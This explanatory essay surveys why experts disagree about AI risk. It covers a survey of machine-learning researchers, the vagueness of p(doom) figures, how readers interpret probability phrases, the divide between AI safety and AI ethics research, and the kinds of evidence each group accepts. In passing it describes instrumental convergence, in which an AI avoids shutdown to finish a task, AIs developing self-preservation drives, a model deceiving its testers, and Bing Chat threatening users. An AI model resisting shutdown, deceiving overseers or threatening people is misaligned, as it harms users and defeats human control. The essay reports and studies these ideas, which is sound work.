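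Some of experts' disagreement about AI risk might arise because they attach different ideas to the same words and don't know one another's concepts. To examine this, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 respondents, about 10% of those contacted, rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. They then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

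People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this set of views the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

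These are clusters of opinions, and they don't divide the experts into two camps. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

Field emphasises the term "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI agent told to book flights cannot book them if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Field reports in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

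People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. In the sample, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% hardly knew that term, at least 14% must have accepted something like the idea while hardly knowing the term.

Experts who knew the safety terms better were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

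The survey can't show that familiarity with these terms makes people more concerned about AI. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so concern may lead to familiarity. Safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs, and most of those in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. They made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people at most. Their average scores on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The link between familiarity and concern is also weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, so the survey may also have missed well-read sceptics.

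The reading experiment was a better test of cause and effect, because Field's software assigned the passages at random. Three of them were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also read for less than five minutes, which is too little time to learn much about AI safety.

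Some of the written comments came from people who understood the argument and rejected it, and knowing more vocabulary would probably not have changed their minds. One objected to extrapolating from trends, and another complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

Field cites p(doom) estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and practically zero from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Even careful definitions are unlikely to close that gap. But when estimates are less extreme, it is often impossible to tell how far two people disagree, because the number alone omits too much.

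A probability of "doom" does not specify which event it refers to. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely but expects machines to take over all important decisions could honestly give a low or a high figure, depending on whether they count that as doom.

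Probability estimates also differ in the period they cover. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and in May 2022 put it above 10%. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, put existential risk from AI over the next 100 years at around 10%. The two estimates look almost the same when quoted without their periods. But if the risk were constant from year to year, 10% by 2070 would mean about 0.22% a year, and 10% over a century about 0.11%. Carlsmith's yearly risk would be at least twice as high, even though his estimate covers only one kind of catastrophe.

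A probability stated on its own also omits the conditions it depends on. One person might say 20%, meaning the risk if governments do nothing, and another might say 2% because she expects governments to step in. They could agree about everything, including the need for government action.

Carlsmith avoided much of this ambiguity by setting out his argument as a series of premises and giving each one a probability, so a critic can say which premise is wrong. He also remarked that the probability of permanent human disempowerment was less ambiguous than that of existential catastrophe. He acknowledged that the method has a bias. Adding premises tends to lower the result because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Ten premises at 90% each, for example, multiply to only 35%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits the figure into four component probabilities, but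 its authors knew of no survey that had asked experts for them.

### Belief and plausibility

A probability doesn't show how much the speaker knows, even when the event, date and conditions are specified. A person who has studied a coin for years and a person who has never seen it can both put the chance of heads at 50%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two more numbers from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory.

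In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and have to estimate how likely a star is on the next roll.

- Belief is the share of the die that you know favours a star, which is 1/6.
- Plausibility is whatever remains after you remove the evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, so it is 4/6.
- Probability requires a guess about the hidden sides. If they resemble the visible ones, of which a third have stars, it is 1/3.

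In general, let C be the strength of the evidence for an event, N the strength of the evidence against it, and I the remaining ignorance, with C + N + I = 1. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N). Since C + N cannot exceed 1, dividing C by it cannot make C smaller, so belief is at most probability. By the same reasoning, the probability that the event does not happen, N / (C + N), is at least N, so probability is at most plausibility. This gives

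belief ≤ probability ≤ plausibility.

The gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance, and without ignorance, belief, probability and plausibility are equal. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility do not always bound probability once an analyst combines conflicting evidence from several experts.

Lohn applies this to a forecasting project in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The figures below are invented, but they produce exactly those probabilities.

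| | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

The two probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but both groups could think the evidence for catastrophe is equally weak and disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is, and so about how much remains unknown. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, whose stated reasons suggest that their beliefs differed too, but nobody had asked them the questions that would settle it.

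Lohn recommends that officials keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

Combining the answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will occur. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, with no evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief rises to 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule the analyst uses for conflicting evidence. A single percentage doesn't show how much of the remainder is ignorance and how much is disbelief, so analysts who interpret it differently could get very different results from the same interviews.

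Lohn's formula for probability also gives 100% when an expert has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it (C = 0.01, N = 0), a figure no sensible person would report. Experts' beliefs are as hard to check as their probabilities, and Lohn concedes that the beliefs may be less accurate, since forecasters have had more practice with probabilities.

### How readers interpret "very likely"

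Many experts prefer phrases such as "unlikely" or "a real possibility" to numbers when describing the chance of a catastrophe. The best evidence on how readers interpret such phrases comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a fixed scale on which "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

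In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people in and around the University of Illinois sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Letting one group look up the official scale at any time helped only a little. Showing two other groups a numerical range next to each phrase reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, still well above the intended 10%.

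A later study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), covered 24 countries and 17 languages. It reports that in all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Verma, Howgego and Padma wrote for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of readers understood the phrases as intended without numbers beside them, and 40% did with numbers. Budescu suggested that some of the remaining readers had let their opinions about the climate affect their answers.

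The overlapping ranges in the IPCC's scale may also be at fault. Officially, a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested statements from US intelligence reports, whose scale has no overlaps, on 924 people. When the numbers appeared in brackets after each phrase, readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 66% on average, compared with 32% without numbers. A link to the scale or a pop-up box made little difference. Writers who want readers to use a definition therefore need to put it in the sentence.

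N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, told SciDev.Net that he saw no reason to change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the phrases and none had seriously objected. But people who misread a phrase usually don't know it, which Budescu and his co-authors call an "illusion of communication".

Phrases with similar numerical meanings can leave different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, people took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "a small probability" about 15%. Yet 53% thought that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% for "a small probability". In other experiments, readers tended to think that forecasts with "unlikely" were based on weaker evidence.

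These experiments didn't involve AI, but people use the same phrases about it. A researcher who calls extinction "unlikely" to sound measured may seem to dispute the warnings, while a colleague with the same estimate who speaks of "a small probability" may seem to endorse them. Häggström avoids calling the risk of an AI catastrophe "nonzero" because the word tends to suggest "very small". The severity of the outcome may instead lead readers to infer a higher probability. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites earlier research in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was worse.

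### Whether to keep p(doom)

These results are a good argument for keeping p(doom), since the usual alternative to a number is a phrase that readers interpret even more loosely. Two people who both say "a serious risk" may not know that their estimates differ, but they would if one said 5% and the other said 50%.

Decisions also require some estimate of likelihood, even if nobody states it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before its last launch even though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to work with rough and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. An official who knows only that a catastrophe has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% would still need something like a probability to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

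The case against p(doom) is that it looks more precise than it is, because it puts an exact number on a vaguely defined event. The IPCC's phrases for probability are often vague, but the events they describe are fairly well defined. Budescu and his co-authors advise writers to define an event as precisely as possible before giving its probability, which a p(doom) figure given alone does not do. Averaging these figures adds to the problem, because the average of one person's estimate for extinction and another's for disempowerment is not the probability of any particular event. Lohn's objection would apply even if everyone defined the event in the same way, since a single percentage cannot show whether it reflects weak evidence or strong evidence that points both ways.

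Most of these objections are to quoting the probability alone, and even Lohn wants officials to keep asking for it. A critic would know what to dispute in a fuller statement, such as "I put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% if governments pass no new laws, and I have little evidence either way", though it is too long for a headline. Reporting belief and plausibility could also cause misunderstandings. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers", and a newspaper reader who learns that experts consider a catastrophe 99% plausible will probably think the experts expect one.

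## Competing priorities: present harms and future catastrophes

People who agree on what "existential risk" means, and even on how probable it is, can still disagree about how much money and attention it deserves while AI is already harming people. AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers disagree in this way. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and has historically centred on advanced systems that act against human intentions. AI ethics research deals with accountability and with bias, injustice and other harms of AI systems as people build and use them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls the ethics side's standard complaint the distraction argument and the safety side's the scoping argument.

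### The distraction argument

According to the distraction argument, talk of catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, many of them in marginalised groups. Someone who loses a job or a loan to biased software has to wait while researchers work on a danger that may never arise. Roytburg and Miller call this wait "deferred justice". People who think catastrophe is possible can still accept the argument if they believe that resources are limited and that a dramatic danger attracts more of them than its probability justifies.

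Some critics add that talk of AI catastrophe benefits the wrong people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to sources including a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for better AI, helps companies attract investment and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related objection on behalf of the global South. One of its authors accuses wealthy advocates of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". But the article also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for poorer countries.

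Swoboda, Uuk and their co-authors break the distraction argument into the claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, moves companies' public statements towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They find little support for any of these claims. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives were already influential, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

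Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. The team's examples don't fully support its conclusion. They show that politicians kept passing laws about present harms, but not how many they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. The veto example is also out of date, since American states now have at least three AI safety laws. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might spend heavily on cleaning training data, which someone worried about catastrophe might consider ineffective.

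Another reply is that the two kinds of harm are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. If AI-generated falsehoods lead people to distrust health officials, for example, the next pandemic may kill more of them. Some work on present harms would then also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The overlap is partial, though, because correcting a biased loan model does little to keep a superhuman AI under control.

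### The scoping argument

According to the scoping argument, AI ethics researchers often make demands that engineers cannot act on. Calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right, but a programmer can't tell from them what to change in a model or its training.

Suppose a lender's software assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in one group and 40 in the other would repay. Software that predicted repayment perfectly would approve those 60 and 40 people, so the approval rates would differ. To approve 50 people from each group, it would have to refuse ten who would repay and accept ten who would not. An engineer whose only instruction is to make the software fair can't tell which version to build.

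The example also suggests an answer to the scoping argument. Either version is easy to program, but the choice between them depends on values that engineering cannot determine. Other remedies change the institution and leave the model as it is, such as giving rejected applicants the right to appeal to a human.

Ethics researchers have also produced practical tools. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists methods for detecting bias, datasheets that document training data, and model cards, which describe a model's purpose and performance. The study also shows that ethics researchers themselves worry about vagueness. When cataloguing the risks in ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the label "unactionable normative frameworks" 60 times, compared with 843 times for bias in automated decisions.

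A precise target can also be a poor one. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One technical researcher called scoring models from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary". Another said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", a definition that researcher's own work had taken for granted. Safety researchers therefore also need someone to define what counts as harm.

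### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers to find out how researchers handle these tensions. The two main AI ethics conferences supplied 1,775 of them, and the other 1,780 came from an earlier collection of safety papers and from 35 safety organisations and researchers. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna then read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4.

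- **Engagement** is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper that never mentions the other field scores 1, and one that cites it in passing scores 2. A paper scores 3 if the other field's positions are a major thread and 4 if they are the central topic.
- **Integration** is how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that stays within its own field, or treats the other only as an opponent, scores 1. Including topics from both fields in passing earns a 2, arguing that their concerns are connected earns a 3, and building a joint framework or method earns a 4.

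Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes. The figures leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics papers made up 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and some of these 26 argued that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers made up 38 of the 59 bridging papers.

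To check the language model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 random ones from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly reflect the model's influence on their scores.

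The sample of 100 is also too small to show that the model missed few papers. Even if it had classified all 100 correctly, up to about 3% of the disengaged group could be misclassified. That is around 100 papers, compared with 163 in the three rare modes combined. With that many errors, disengagement would still account for more than nine in ten papers.

This silence need not mean hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the model could only detect that a paper did not discuss the other field. A researcher who reports a better way to detect bias in face recognition has little reason to discuss runaway AI. The scoring rules were also strict, so an ethics paper about techniques for aligning chatbots scored 1 for engagement unless it addressed safety researchers' positions. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers did refer to the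 other field, though usually only in passing. Without a similar count for another pair of neighbouring fields, it is hard to say whether 95% is unusual.

The two fields also share many problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Their papers have grown more alike, although AI writing tools may explain part of the trend.

Even the papers that do engage seldom reject the other field's concerns outright. A second language model recorded the positions that the 163 papers in the rare modes took on particular risks and remedies. Of its 1,254 entries, 71% were endorsements, 26% were conditional and only 1.4% disputed the risk or remedy, though nobody compared these entries with human judgements. The topics of these papers lean towards values and governance, which gives the scoping argument some support. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust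 against errors and attacks, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied who co-authors papers on safety and ethics. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either topic from 102,329 presented at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified authors as pure safety if their papers matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if their papers matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise.

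Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field. They report 83.1%, and conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people who both work exclusively on safety or both work exclusively on ethics.

That conclusion is hard to square with their own count of authors. The network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 51% of them were mixed. The paper doesn't explain how these authors enter the calculation, but its other figures give a clue. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of links went to other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers 68.2% went to other ethics researchers. Suppose that 1,000 links joined a safety author to an ethics author. Then:

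- safety–safety links = 1,000 × 73.5 / 26.5 ≈ 2,774
- ethics–ethics links = 1,000 × 68.2 / 31.8 ≈ 2,145
- homophily = (2,774 + 2,145) / (2,774 + 2,145 + 1,000) ≈ 83.1%

This matches the published figure without any mixed authors, so Roytburg and Miller probably either left them out or assigned each to one of the two fields. If they left them out, 83.1% describes only the half of the network without mixed authors. If they assigned them, many of the links counted as within a field join people who have worked on both.

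The divide is real in either case, because only about half of the links would have stayed within one field if the researchers in this calculation had chosen partners regardless of field. The 51% may also overstate how many people work in both fields. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so an ethics researcher who validated a questionnaire could be counted as working in both.

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results refer to authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few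 prolific people connect everyone else, and very little comes from the divide between the fields.

They also counted the pairs of authors connected by a chain of at most five links. Such chains connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Within each field, they connected 15.0% of ethics pairs and 23.6% of safety pairs. An ethics researcher was thus slightly more likely to be within five links of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to form a looser network than safety researchers do.

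People choose co-authors for many reasons besides agreement, such as a shared department or grant. Bo and colleagues concluded from their interviews that the obstacle to working across the divide was a lack of access to people and knowledge, not disagreement about what matters. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so their participants were probably friendlier to the other field than most.

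### Testing the distraction argument on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming stories change what readers worry about. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

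Headlines about existential risk did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were true of readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The changes in those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
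|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The one sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person about every harm instead of one of each type. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the third experiment, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely among its participants. But they were all American, and half of the people in the second experiment were British, so an effect in Britain remains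 possible.

Participants read a few headlines once, so their ratings can't show the effect of years of news coverage. They also rated each danger separately and could give all of them high scores, whereas a newspaper editor with one free slot has to choose between a story about extinction and one about biased hiring software.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The safety side, which the essay supports, welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's result, but the essay objects to Hoes's social media announcement as insulting because she called existential risk "sci-fi doom". Hoes's own claim in a University of Zurich press release was more careful than the essay's. She said only that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current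 ones.

### Funding and lawmaking

A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget, and a legislative committee with time for one hearing has to pick a subject. The distraction argument is largely about such choices, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats their experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals, but describes the question as still open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

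The evidence on institutions is thin and mixed. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was about four times as much per year as the foundation's 2021 grant to the group, which was $570,000 over five years. However, the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 devoted three of its four round tables on risk to subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider that emphasis natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits focus on global warming rather than local air pollution. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that even at a conference meant for both fields, "the safety groups have money and presence".

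Critics may also be looking at the share of funding that goes to present harms, while safety advocates look at the amount. Suppose funders spend $10 million a year on the harms of AI, 80% of it on present harms. Warnings of catastrophe then persuade them to spend $30 million, but only 40% of it on present harms. The share for present harms has halved, while the amount has risen from $8 million to $12 million. The critics' claim that ethics research has lost ground and the safety advocates' claim that it has gained money would both be true. To find out whether anything like this has happened, researchers would need to compare funders and legislatures that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not.

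### Coalitions and the devil shift

Political scientists have studied long disputes of this kind in other areas of policy, and one of the best-known theories is Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework. In his account, researchers, officials, journalists and campaigners form lasting coalitions around shared beliefs about how serious a problem is and what government should do. Members readily change their minds about details, but rarely about those central beliefs.

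The framework implies that people are allies if they want similar policies, whatever their field. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* uses it to study the Biden years and identifies two coalitions, one favouring minimal regulation and the other stricter controls. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher who both want binding rules would be in the same coalition. This would help explain why Gebru, Bender and their co-authors could endorse several recommendations in the 2023 pause letter while condemning the letter itself. The coalitions may not have settled yet. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) note in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan.

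*The Devil Shift* (Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin, 1987) examined the tendency of opponents in policy disputes to see each other as more powerful and more malicious than they are. *According to my professor anyway* (2008), a student's blog post about Sabatier's teaching, explains how this tendency can arise. People overlook some of the evidence against their own position and underrate the rest, so opponents who rely on that evidence seem to be exaggerating or lying.

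The psychology paper *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* found a similar pattern among partisans on abortion and on politics in general, who exaggerated how far their opponents disagreed with them, especially about the values that mattered most to their own side. If the same is true in debates about AI risk, ethics researchers underestimate how much safety researchers care about injustice, and safety researchers underestimate how much ethics researchers care about the future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention stereotypes that fit this prediction. One is that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most. Another is that ethics researchers deny that AI is capable of much.

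Researchers in the survey by Bo and her co-authors disagreed less than such stereotypes suggest. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers rated the severity of four risks similarly, and the full sample rated both human extinction and biased decisions as high risks. Still, a harsh view of an opponent is a devil shift only if it is exaggerated, and the remark about safety groups' money may be accurate.

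### Conflicting frames

Donald Schön and Martin Rein argued instead, in their 1994 book *Frame Reflection*, that stubborn policy disputes arise when each side has its own frame, a way of seeing the situation that determines what the problem is and which facts matter. More evidence won't settle such a dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the evidence has to show and who has to provide it.

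Suppose an employer's software keeps rejecting qualified women. Safety and ethics researchers could agree on the facts of the case and still recommend different remedies. As Roytburg and Miller describe the two fields, a safety researcher would tend to conclude that the developers gave the system the wrong objective, and would recommend a better one and more testing. An ethics researcher would tend to see software that reproduces an old inequality, and would ask who chose the objective and whether the employer should use the software at all.

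Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, finds a similar split in how researchers evaluate AI. Some test a model as an isolated predictor, while others study it together with the people and institutions that use it. *WHO and artificial intelligence* divides the narratives in policy documents into "strong" ones, about humanlike or superintelligent machines, and "weak" ones, about specific applications. Officials thinking of a superintelligent machine will probably want different rules from officials thinking of a hospital scheduling tool, even if both say they are regulating AI.

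The two theories imply different remedies. If the devil shift keeps the dispute going, showing each side what the other really believes should calm it. If frames sustain it, the two sides could still disagree about what the problem is even if they could describe each other's views perfectly. The answers Bo and colleagues collected partly fit both theories. Respondents largely agreed about how serious the dangers are, but technical researchers were less convinced than sociotechnical ones that studies of human subjects are a useful way to investigate them.

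## What each group accepts as evidence

People who agree on the problem can still disagree about what would prove it, and accuse each other of ignoring the evidence. A campaigner may point to a loan applicant rejected by biased software, and a safety researcher to an experiment in which a model deceived its testers. A company lawyer may accept neither, because no court has found that anyone broke the law.

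### Seven kinds of evidence

Critics, journalists and AI ethics researchers rely most on documented harms. A documented harm proves that something can go wrong and identifies who suffered. The standard objection is that it can't reveal a danger without precedent. The record is also incomplete. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023 and that the company never published a report on the cause. People also disagree about how much harm is enough to justify action. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre, dismissed action on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem", though ethics researchers have studied biased software for years.

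AI companies, government testers and many safety researchers prefer laboratory tests of models, which can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone gets hurt. British officials have themselves raised the objection that laboratory conditions are artificial. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre, says that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real weaknesses. For that reason, officials held weekly sessions in which AI scanned the government's own public code. A test can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and his co-authors cite a review that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly tracked a model's general capability.

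Forecasts give planners a date or a probability, and safety researchers and executives use them often. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that nobody has past data for calibrating an estimate of the risk from AGI. Their objection is weaker against short-range forecasts, which anyone can soon check. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. The earlier rate would multiply the length by 2.8 in a year, and the later rate by 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the projections again.

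Safety researchers and philosophers also offer theoretical arguments, which show what follows from certain premises. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, argues that guaranteeing that a superintelligent AI stays safe forever would be like writing the most complex software in history without a single bug. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replies that such arguments aren't science because they can't be tested. But a theory can prompt people to look for evidence. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who recount that researchers predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction led others to check.

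Economists and optimists about jobs favor historical base rates, meaning how often similar things happened in the past. They note that earlier machines created new work as well as destroying old work. One objection is that AI may not resemble earlier machines. A short record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before breaking apart on its tenth. A shuttle with a one-in-five chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine flights about 13% of the time (0.8⁹), so nine successes could not rule out even a risk that high.

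Courts, company lawyers and enforcement agencies work with legal proof. A civil court typically asks whether a defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court can use this proof to establish who is responsible and make them pay, but the proof comes after the harm and depends on documents that companies have reason not to write. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website that warns businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help an opposing lawyer.

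Members of the public often argue from personal experience, which can expose harms that researchers haven't thought to measure. Western research on fairness, for instance, concentrates on race and gender, but someone who has lived in India would know to ask about caste, religion and language too. Sceptics answer that one person's experience may be unusual. It may also be hard to interpret, because a rejected job applicant rarely learns whether software made the decision.

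### How much probability is enough

People who ask for more evidence seldom say how much would satisfy them. Decision theory offers a simple rule: act when the probability of the harm (p) times the loss it would cause (L) exceeds the cost of acting (C). The threshold is therefore

p > C / L.

Suppose the loss would be 100 and acting costs 1, in any unit. The threshold is then 1%.

| Estimated probability | Expected loss | Worth acting at a cost of 1? |
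|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | No |
| 5% | 5 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | Yes |

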